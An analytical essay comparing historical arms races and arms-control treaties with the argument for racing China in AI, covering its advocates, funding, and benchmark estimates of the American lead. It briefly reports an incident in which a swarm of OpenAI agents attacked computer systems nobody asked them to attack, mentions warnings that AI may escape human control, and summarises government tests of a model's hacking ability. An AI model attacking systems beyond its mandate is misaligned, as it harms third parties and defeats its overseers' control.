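Thielmann and Costlow disagree about whether American missile defences now have a similar effect on Russia and China. Thielmann argues that Washington has repeatedly justified the defences with exaggerated forecasts about weaker countries. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, and Iran had not tested one when Thielmann wrote. Meanwhile, Russia and China were preparing for what the American defences might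 become. When the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in June 2002, Russia announced it would abandon START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 President Putin unveiled six new nuclear weapons and said they would defeat American defences.

Costlow, a former Pentagon adviser on missile defence, replies that if American defences provoked a build-up, Russia should have added missiles after 2000, when a US withdrawal from the treaty became a serious possibility. Instead, its long-range land and submarine missiles fell from 1,104 in 2000 to 777 in 2005 and about 490 in 2010. The warheads on them fell from 5,116 to 1,666 over the same decade, and had risen only to 1,856 when he wrote. China did expand, from about 20 ICBMs in 2000 to about 98 in 2020, plus 48 submarine missiles. But Costlow points out that American conventional forces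 in the Pacific were also improving, and that US intelligence had projected Chinese growth two years before President Bush decided to leave the treaty.

The Russian totals are weaker evidence than they look. Russia was retiring old Soviet missiles, and arms treaties limited what it could keep, so its force could have shrunk even if American defences made it shrink less. Russia also kept some of the missiles that START II would have banned, which a falling total does not show. However, Thielmann says START II favoured the United States, so Moscow may have welcomed an excuse to drop it.

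Costlow is more convincing when he argues that some of Putin's new weapons may not be responses to missile defence. The heavy missile replaces an older one of the same kind, and Russia might have wanted a hypersonic glider anyway, because radars detect it late. He grants that the nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile look like direct answers to missile defence, but doubts that Russia will build many of them. But the glider's Soviet forerunner was a countermeasure to SDI, so the glider looks more like a response than he allows.

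American defences have therefore had a clearer effect on the kinds of weapons Russia builds than on the number. That is not necessarily bad for the United States, since Costlow argues that money spent on a redundant torpedo is money Russia cannot spend on something more dangerous. The effect on China is still unclear. Its arsenal has grown much faster since Costlow wrote, but missile defence may not be the cause.

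### Disputes that became wars

Political scientists who study arms races and war usually start with disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They then compare how often these disputes became wars after both sides had built up their forces with how often they did so without a build-up.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, he estimated how fast the two countries' military spending had been growing, multiplied the two rates together, and counted a high product as an arms race. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with a race and in 3 of the 71 without one. Wallace drew conclusions from this for the American debate at the time about an arms treaty with Moscow.

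Critics soon found two problems with Wallace's method. It gave the same score, 90, to a pair of countries whose military spending was growing at 45 and 2 per cent as to a pair growing at 9 and 10 per cent, although only the second pair was racing. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, which supplied most of his 23 cases. Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, corrected for both problems and studied major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about 13 per cent of the others. The sample had only a dozen or so mutual build-ups, so that difference could easily be chance. Almost 77 per cent of the wars did not follow a mutual build-up.

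Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a positive link between arms races and war every time, even after removing the disputed pairs from the world wars. On a longer list of 257 major-power disputes, using Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes with a build-up became wars, compared with 17 of the other 204. If build-ups made no difference, we would expect about 6 of the 53 to become wars. The share of disputes with a build-up that became wars was almost the same as Diehl's, but the difference was more convincing because the share among the other disputes was lower and there were more cases of both kinds.

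Sample also found that many races Wallace and Diehl classed as peaceful involved countries that went to war with each other within five years. That supports her case only if counting wars over the extra five years does not also raise the rate of war for disputes without a race.

All these studies had a more basic flaw in that they looked only at disputes. If arming deters a rival from starting a dispute at all, that success is missing from their data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 pairs of hostile neighbours do not arm, 40 of them get into disputes, and 4 of the disputes become wars. Another 100 pairs do arm, but only 10 get into disputes, and 2 of those become wars. A study of disputes would find that arming doubled the risk of war, from 10 to 20 per cent, when it had halved the number of wars.

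In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races from 1816 to 1993 between strategic rivals, states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, without reference to whether they had disputes. Rivals that were racing had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not. This is the best evidence in the older literature against the view that mutual arming deters conflict.

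Their results still depend on what counts as a race. The political scientist Steven Miller reconstructed their list in his dataset *mmb_war*. He explains in the notes that he removed Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s because he could find only one year of Somali mobilisation. The two countries went to war in 1977, so his decision removes a race that ended in war. The overall pattern still appears in his data, which cover confrontations between strategic rivals and count a conflict as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths.

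| Study | Cases | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 major-power disputes | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | Major-power disputes, 1816–1970 | 25% | About 13% |
| Sample | 257 major-power disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *mmb_war* | 2,324 confrontations between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Sample later extended her work to smaller states. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), she found that build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate under nearly all conditions. According to a review by Nioutsikos and colleagues, she found the link between build-ups and war among major powers only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, but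 major powers have hardly fought each other since 1945, so there are very few wars from which to estimate the effect of build-ups.

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) combined data on conflict and defence budgets for 161 countries over 75 years. They found, by contrast, that increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run. Benmelech and Monteiro's result need not contradict that of Gibler and colleagues, because a country can raise its budget without any rival doing the same, and most of the 161 countries are not in an arms race. They also found that higher spending led to more battlefield casualties. If a build-up cut the chance of war from 10 to 9 per cent but made the war a fifth deadlier, expected deaths would rise by 8 per cent.

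### Arming because war is coming

None of these percentages shows that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they expect a war, as Britain did in the late 1930s. That case appears in the statistics as a race followed by a war, but Britain would not have prevented the war by staying unarmed. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a reply to Sample, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, meaning that something else, such as a territorial quarrel, produces both the race and the war.

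Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation, and still found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more escalation. But it is hard to measure how hostile two countries were in a given year. One standard list counts Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, as strategic rivals continuously from 1827 to 1930, so it cannot show whether an approaching crisis led them to arm in a particular year.

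The same two countries show how weapons can create a reason for war. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. Nioutsikos and colleagues recount that the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, seriously considered attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready. Britain seized the Ottoman ships when the First World War broke out. In a table of races and wars, this would count as a race that ended peacefully.

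The prospect of an arms race can also cause a war. In Fearon's model, two states may fight at the outset because they expect building up to a stable balance to cost more than it is worth. Such a war would appear in the statistics as a war without a race.

War is not the normal result of an arms race. In every study after Wallace's, about three quarters or more of the disputes with a build-up did not become wars, so critics who say that races always end in war have little statistical support. Governments that say "peace through strength" is a general law also lack much statistical support, because there is no good evidence that mutual build-ups between rivals usually keep the peace.

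An average is only a starting point for judging a particular rivalry. A 21 per cent rate could come from rivalries that all carry about that risk, or from a few that are very dangerous and many that are safe. Dunne found no systematic pattern in military spending when he grouped countries by income, and suggested that spending even between two hostile powers may depend on their whole relationship and on regional events. The averages also don't show whether a particular weapon was a good purchase, because a dollar spent on a vulnerable missile adds as much to a budget total as a dollar spent on a submarine.

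### What the treaties of 1922 and 1972 stopped

Agreements to limit arms offer another test, because one can compare what rivals built before and after them, but there are few. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that states have tried to limit arming comprehensively only between the world wars and at the beginning of the Cold War. For two narrower agreements, on particular weapons, clear records show what countries built next.

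The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battle cruisers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It restricted the first three to total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3 and each new ship to 35,000 tons. The United States stopped work on seven battleships and six battle cruisers. Apart from two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain, the three largest navies laid down no new battleships or battle cruisers until 1937, just after the limits expired.

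Some of those ships might never have been finished anyway. Congress was reluctant to pay for them, Britain was deep in debt, and the navy was taking about a third of Japan's national budget. But without a treaty, each government would have had to cancel its ships while its rivals kept theirs. The long pause and the quick return to building suggest that the treaty had an effect, though Japan's relations with the other two were also far more hostile by 1937, which may also help explain the return.

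The navies competed in other ships instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built many at or near that size. Talks on cruisers failed in Geneva in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on totals until 1930. The treaty also allowed countries to finish some of the banned hulls as aircraft carriers. Two that Japan converted, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

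In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. In 1974 they tightened the treaty's limits to 100 interceptors at one site each. The treaty worked much as intended, and neither country built a nationwide defence in the 30 years before the United States withdrew. The Soviets did violate it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States accused them of this in 1984, and in 1989 they admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar.

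The freeze on launchers also held, but the two sides competed instead by putting more warheads on each missile. According to Costlow, Soviet ICBM warheads rose from about 1,500 in 1972 to almost 6,000 in 1982, and submarine warheads from 500 to about 1,500. He takes this as proof that American restraint on missile defence did nothing to slow the Soviet build-up. But the United States had fielded multiple warheads first and the Soviets were catching up, so they had reason to add warheads regardless of American missile defence. Nobody can say how many more they would have built against a large American defence.

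Governments also tend to limit the weapons they can most easily do without. The treaty limiting missile defences required little sacrifice from the United States, which shut down its only site in 1976, within a year of fielding it, because the site was not worth the cost. The United States kept its multiple warheads, in which it was ahead in 1972, and Soviet multiple warheads later raised fears of a "window of vulnerability".

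## The case made for racing China in AI, and who makes it

Americans who want to beat China at AI do not agree on what winning would mean. They have cited the race to argue for larger military budgets, a crash programme to build AGI, fewer regulations, and either tighter or looser controls on chip exports. AI is also much harder to count than battleships or missile launchers, which governments have been able to limit partly because inspectors can count them.

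Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the argument to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence companies soon began to cite the plan.

### From a larger budget to a crash programme

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence bill for 2019, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, published with the final report in March 2021, he and his deputy wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners pointed to China's plans, resources and progress, and HSToday quotes their judgement that China was "determined to surpass us in AI leadership". This was a claim about the first two premises, and it was more about what China might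 soon have than what it had already fielded.

The commission asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Debrief reported that it also wanted non-defence spending on AI to double every year. The commissioners quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that governments have the most room to act when they know the least. That is a good reason to act early, but acting with so little knowledge is likely to lead to mistakes.

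Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness" in 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electric power, and expected the US government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

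His argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. If the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently, then even a small gap is intolerable and almost any sacrifice is justified. The reasoning is valid, but it makes the size of the programme depend on a claim about the future that nobody can yet check.

One of his forecasts did have a date. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic said Chinese labs were keeping up through talented staff, evasion of chip controls and copying from the outputs of American models. It did not mention stolen breakthroughs. Some may have leaked unnoticed, but leaks do not seem to be the main reason the gap is small.

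In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Manhattan Project began when Americans knew that German scientists were studying uranium, but the commission had much less evidence that China was running a crash programme for AGI.

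### The "Sputnik moment" and the Action Plan

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and apparently needed far less compute. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

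DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a reduced-performance chip designed to be legal to sell in China. Advocates interpreted this in whatever way supported the policy they already favoured. A House committee treated the chips as a leak in the export controls. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that controls could hold China back. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's order on AI, because the order had hampered American companies and China would not have done the same to its own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls even more important.

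The comparison with Sputnik was apt, though probably not in the way Schumer intended. Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not that they would soon have hundreds of missiles. R1 likewise proved that a Chinese lab could build a very good model, but it was weaker evidence about the trend and did not show what harm would follow.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". CKGSB's *The digital race* quotes the plan's aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The administration proposed to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage the states from making their own AI rules, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. It also wanted to sell American chips and models abroad.

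The Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a strategy that made speed of adoption the main goal. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. He also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. This is a judgement about premise 5, because unreliable AI is one of the downsides of hurrying.

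### Anthropic's two scenarios

The most detailed version of the argument is *2028*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *2028* describes two ways the world might look in that year. In the first, the US government tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US government does little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting its models to use faster. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because there may be no finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest.

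On premise 1, Anthropic argues that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs working at the frontier of AI, and that China's army is already buying commercial Chinese models.

Premise 2 is more surprising, because the company thinks America's lead in computing power, the most important input, is growing. It cites a projection that Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It therefore warns that the United States may waste a chance to get further ahead. That is a legitimate reason to act, but it differs from the usual claim that a rival is catching up. The argument will also be hard to test, since advocates can credit the controls if the lead grows and blame loopholes if it shrinks.

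Anthropic names several harms under premise 3. AI could let an authoritarian government watch and repress people without large numbers of loyal officials. A government that controlled a model with new military abilities could field those abilities "in weeks, not years". In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as good at this, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Close competition might also tempt labs in both countries to skip safety tests.

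Most of the proposed measures are restrictions. Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, prevent foreign data centres from renting American chips to Chinese labs, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, in this case obtained through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In addition, it supports exports of American AI to other countries.

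On premise 5, Anthropic addresses the objection that controls will push China to make its own chips. It replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on this years before the controls began and is still far behind. But it says little about how else Beijing might respond, and expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might instead move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. They would be most tempted to do so if they shared Anthropic's belief that the next two years will be decisive.

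### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticised seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He complained that in January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and that the date had since slipped to 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with their arriving in 2026 or 2027. Ding also joked that AGI has been two years away for as long as he has worked in the field. The joke is much less convincing now, given how much AI has achieved since May. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points to AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

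Ding's better objection is that inventing a technology and using it widely are different things. He studied more than ten technologies that, like electricity, have uses throughout the economy, and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than Anthropic assumes. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

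If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for chip controls is much weaker, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and the controls might be useless by the time they mattered. If AI starts to matter within two years, a temporary advantage could be enough. Much of the disagreement over premises 4 and 5 comes from different estimates of how soon AI will affect national power.

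Neither timetable is likely to be right for every use. A cyber weapon could spread in weeks, because a government can find flaws in software without reorganising its army. Drone swarms would take longer, because they need factories, trained units and years of practice. Ding grants that AI which improves itself might spread faster than earlier technologies, but a few sentences on that possibility are too little now that AI does much of the work of building its successors. He fairly points out that the tools used for cyber attacks also help defenders. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

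Ding also doubts that the choice is between an American system and a Chinese one. He notes that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. He also warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to work with China on safety, something Anthropic says it wants to do.

### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. AI was advancing much faster, he wrote, because it was increasingly building the next generation of AI. An incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack also alarmed him. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with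 authoritarian ones.

*Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) finds it odd that many leading figures believe both that AI is so dangerous that everyone must slow down and that America must go as fast as it can. Amodei reconciles the two beliefs by treating a lead over China as time to spend on safety. In a passage that Bauschard discusses, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

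If American models are eight months ahead, Amodei's rule would let American companies spend up to eight more months on testing before a Chinese lab caught up. If better chip controls stretched the lead to 18 months, the companies would gain another ten. He therefore supports both the controls and the slowdown, to allow more time for testing.

The rule assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace while American labs slowed. But if Chinese labs stay close partly by copying American models, as Anthropic says, a slowdown would leave them less to copy and reduce the American lead by less than Amodei assumes. Soviet scientists likewise learned from American tests in the 1950s that a superbomb could work. Nobody knows how much an American slowdown would hold back Chinese labs, and the effect would shrink if they came to rely on their own methods.

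Bauschard sees another contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control, since Amodei also imagines it as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. The criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they avoided this they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks which lead matters, because a country can have the best model for mathematics and still be behind in drones, factories or cyber defence.

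The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that at the same event he predicted a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. If he is right, there is little reason to give up any of the lead for safety.

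### Three ways to win

The advocates have at least three goals in mind, and these lead to different policies on selling chips to China.

| What winning means | Who argues for it | Advanced chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI or superintelligence first | Aschenbrenner, and to a large extent Anthropic | Withhold them |
| Having the world run on American technology | Sacks, Nvidia | Sell at least some |
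| Putting AI into military use faster | The Pentagon's 2026 strategy | Not the main issue |

People who hold the first view want to deny Chinese labs compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American export controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. The Biden administration introduced the broad controls in October 2022, and its officials grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

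Several of Trump's advisers do not share that belief. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks thinks America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather have Chinese AI depend on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. The administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

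On the first view, selling 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a Chinese lab is a serious loss, because the lab can train better models. On the second, it may be a gain, because the lab's engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei loses a customer. There is some evidence for both views. Anthropic points out that Chinese executives say a shortage of chips is holding them back. According to Liu and Widder, Chinese engineers who celebrated DeepSeek's success also noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying chips will only speed up the search for Chinese substitutes, whereas Anthropic sees little sign that those substitutes will close the gap.

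The positions overlap in places. Anthropic also wants to export American AI, but not the best chips to China. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution supports export controls, even though he thinks the long-run winner will be the country that turns AI into the broadest economic gains. Saying "America must beat China" doesn't settle whether to sell China a chip. An advocate first has to say which contest matters most and how soon it will be decided.

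### Public money and private money

The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. More recent requests are much larger but cover more than AI. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for drones. For 2027 it asked for more than $50 billion for its autonomous warfare group, largely for drones and related equipment. These are requests, not money spent, and the later ones include airframes, engines and warheads, which drones need whether or not AI flies them. The increase from $1.8 billion to more than $50 billion therefore doesn't show that spending on AI software rose thirtyfold.

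Most American money for AI is private. *Yapay zekâ için lobi savaşı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper BirGün, puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 60 times the Pentagon's AI budget request for that year. Investors expect profits, and most would presumably have invested without competition from China.

This makes the AI case unlike the missile gap. The Air Force needed Congress to pay for its missiles, whereas AI companies mostly need permission to build data centres, train on copyrighted books and release models without passing a government test. The programme's sacrifices under premise 5 therefore include safety rules that Congress does not pass, and these do not appear in any budget.

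### Who gains from the argument

Companies have used the Chinese threat to support many different requests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, ran a website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where they said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the government on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

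These examples come from a Transformer article that draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. The most damaging one is from 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch.

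Some advocates gained directly. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The industry has also paid to spread the message. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million. *WIRED* found that a linked group was paying influencers to describe China as a technological threat. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, in People's Daily, puts the price at about $5,000 a video, but the Chinese Communist Party owns the newspaper and has its own reasons to publicise the story.

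The argument has support from both parties in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and that several senators then took up the theme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both said at a May 2025 hearing that they wanted to win against China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

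*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is only about that particular race, so it is compatible with China wanting to compete. Liu and Widder compared official texts and online discussions about DeepSeek in both countries, and found that Xinhua celebrated R1 for putting China ahead and leaving America to follow.

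They also describe a circular pattern in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the race is real. For example, export controls led to the H800 chip, and DeepSeek's success with it led American officials to call for more controls. But a comparison of what people said about DeepSeek can't show how good Chinese models are, so it doesn't test premise 1.

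The critics have connections too. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls. The article criticises those groups, so the shared funding probably did not soften its criticism.

People who profit from an argument may still be right, or at least closer to the truth than others, as the Army and the Navy were about Soviet missiles. In AI, companies with different interests also check one another to some extent. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic, which sells access to models and competes with Chinese labs, wants to deny them chips. Each says its policy is the way to beat China, and they cannot both be right about the chips. Because each company's view matches its business, there is good reason to look for evidence from people who sell neither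 chips nor models.

The same companies also ask for rules, which greed alone does not easily explain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has already let evaluators in. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic should not set the pace, because it is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may well gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But a binding speed limit would also restrain Anthropic, and Amodei would no longer decide the pace, which is what Karpf wants.

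## Measurements of the American lead in AI

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead requires knowing how far ahead they are. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few go as low as two months or as high as nine. The estimates mostly cover the same few models but differ in which tests they use and how they convert scores into months.

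### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it measures the gap as the time since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap was widest in the spring of 2024, just before a Chinese model first outscored GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

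This rule gives shorter gaps than another reasonable rule, which is to count from when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American company releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 155 in June, and that a Chinese lab reaches 150 in August. Epoch would count a gap of two months, because 150 was the best American score until June. The other rule would give seven months, counting from January.

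Something similar may explain a discrepancy in Epoch AI's newer figures. In May 2026 Epoch found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. (Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.) But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by about eight points.

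The scores also have error margins. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 145, with a margin of 141 to 147. The bottom of that range matches an OpenAI model from January 2025 and the top slightly exceeds one from April, so the margin alone spans two and a half months of OpenAI releases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, borrows its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

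chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales ability so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 per cent of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a much smaller difference in success rates.

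CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 to be about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own test results made V4 look level with American models only two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months.

One possible reason for the difference is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. CAISI therefore included two tests that it considered uncontaminated. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on each of three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

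CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which is a good safeguard. But contamination is not the only explanation for that contrast, because the mathematics tests are so easy for current models that their scores can't differ much. Outsiders also can't check a private test. And the overall result depends on CAISI's choice to give five fields equal weight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese model about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber skills.

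Percentages are the least helpful way to describe the gap. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that it had shrunk to 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The analysts compared DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on one benchmark, with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4. Converting that difference into months requires knowing when an American model last scored 81. Estimates also differ. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7 per cent in April (Caixin Global, 2026), a month before Bloomberg's analysts put it at 9 per cent.

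### Kimi K3 and its successors

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had caught up.

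A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of K3's hacking skills. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code, while K3 did this with none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

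An average score understates what a model can do for an attacker who can keep trying. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A real network would be harder to attack, because the test network had no defenders and was built with an attack path.

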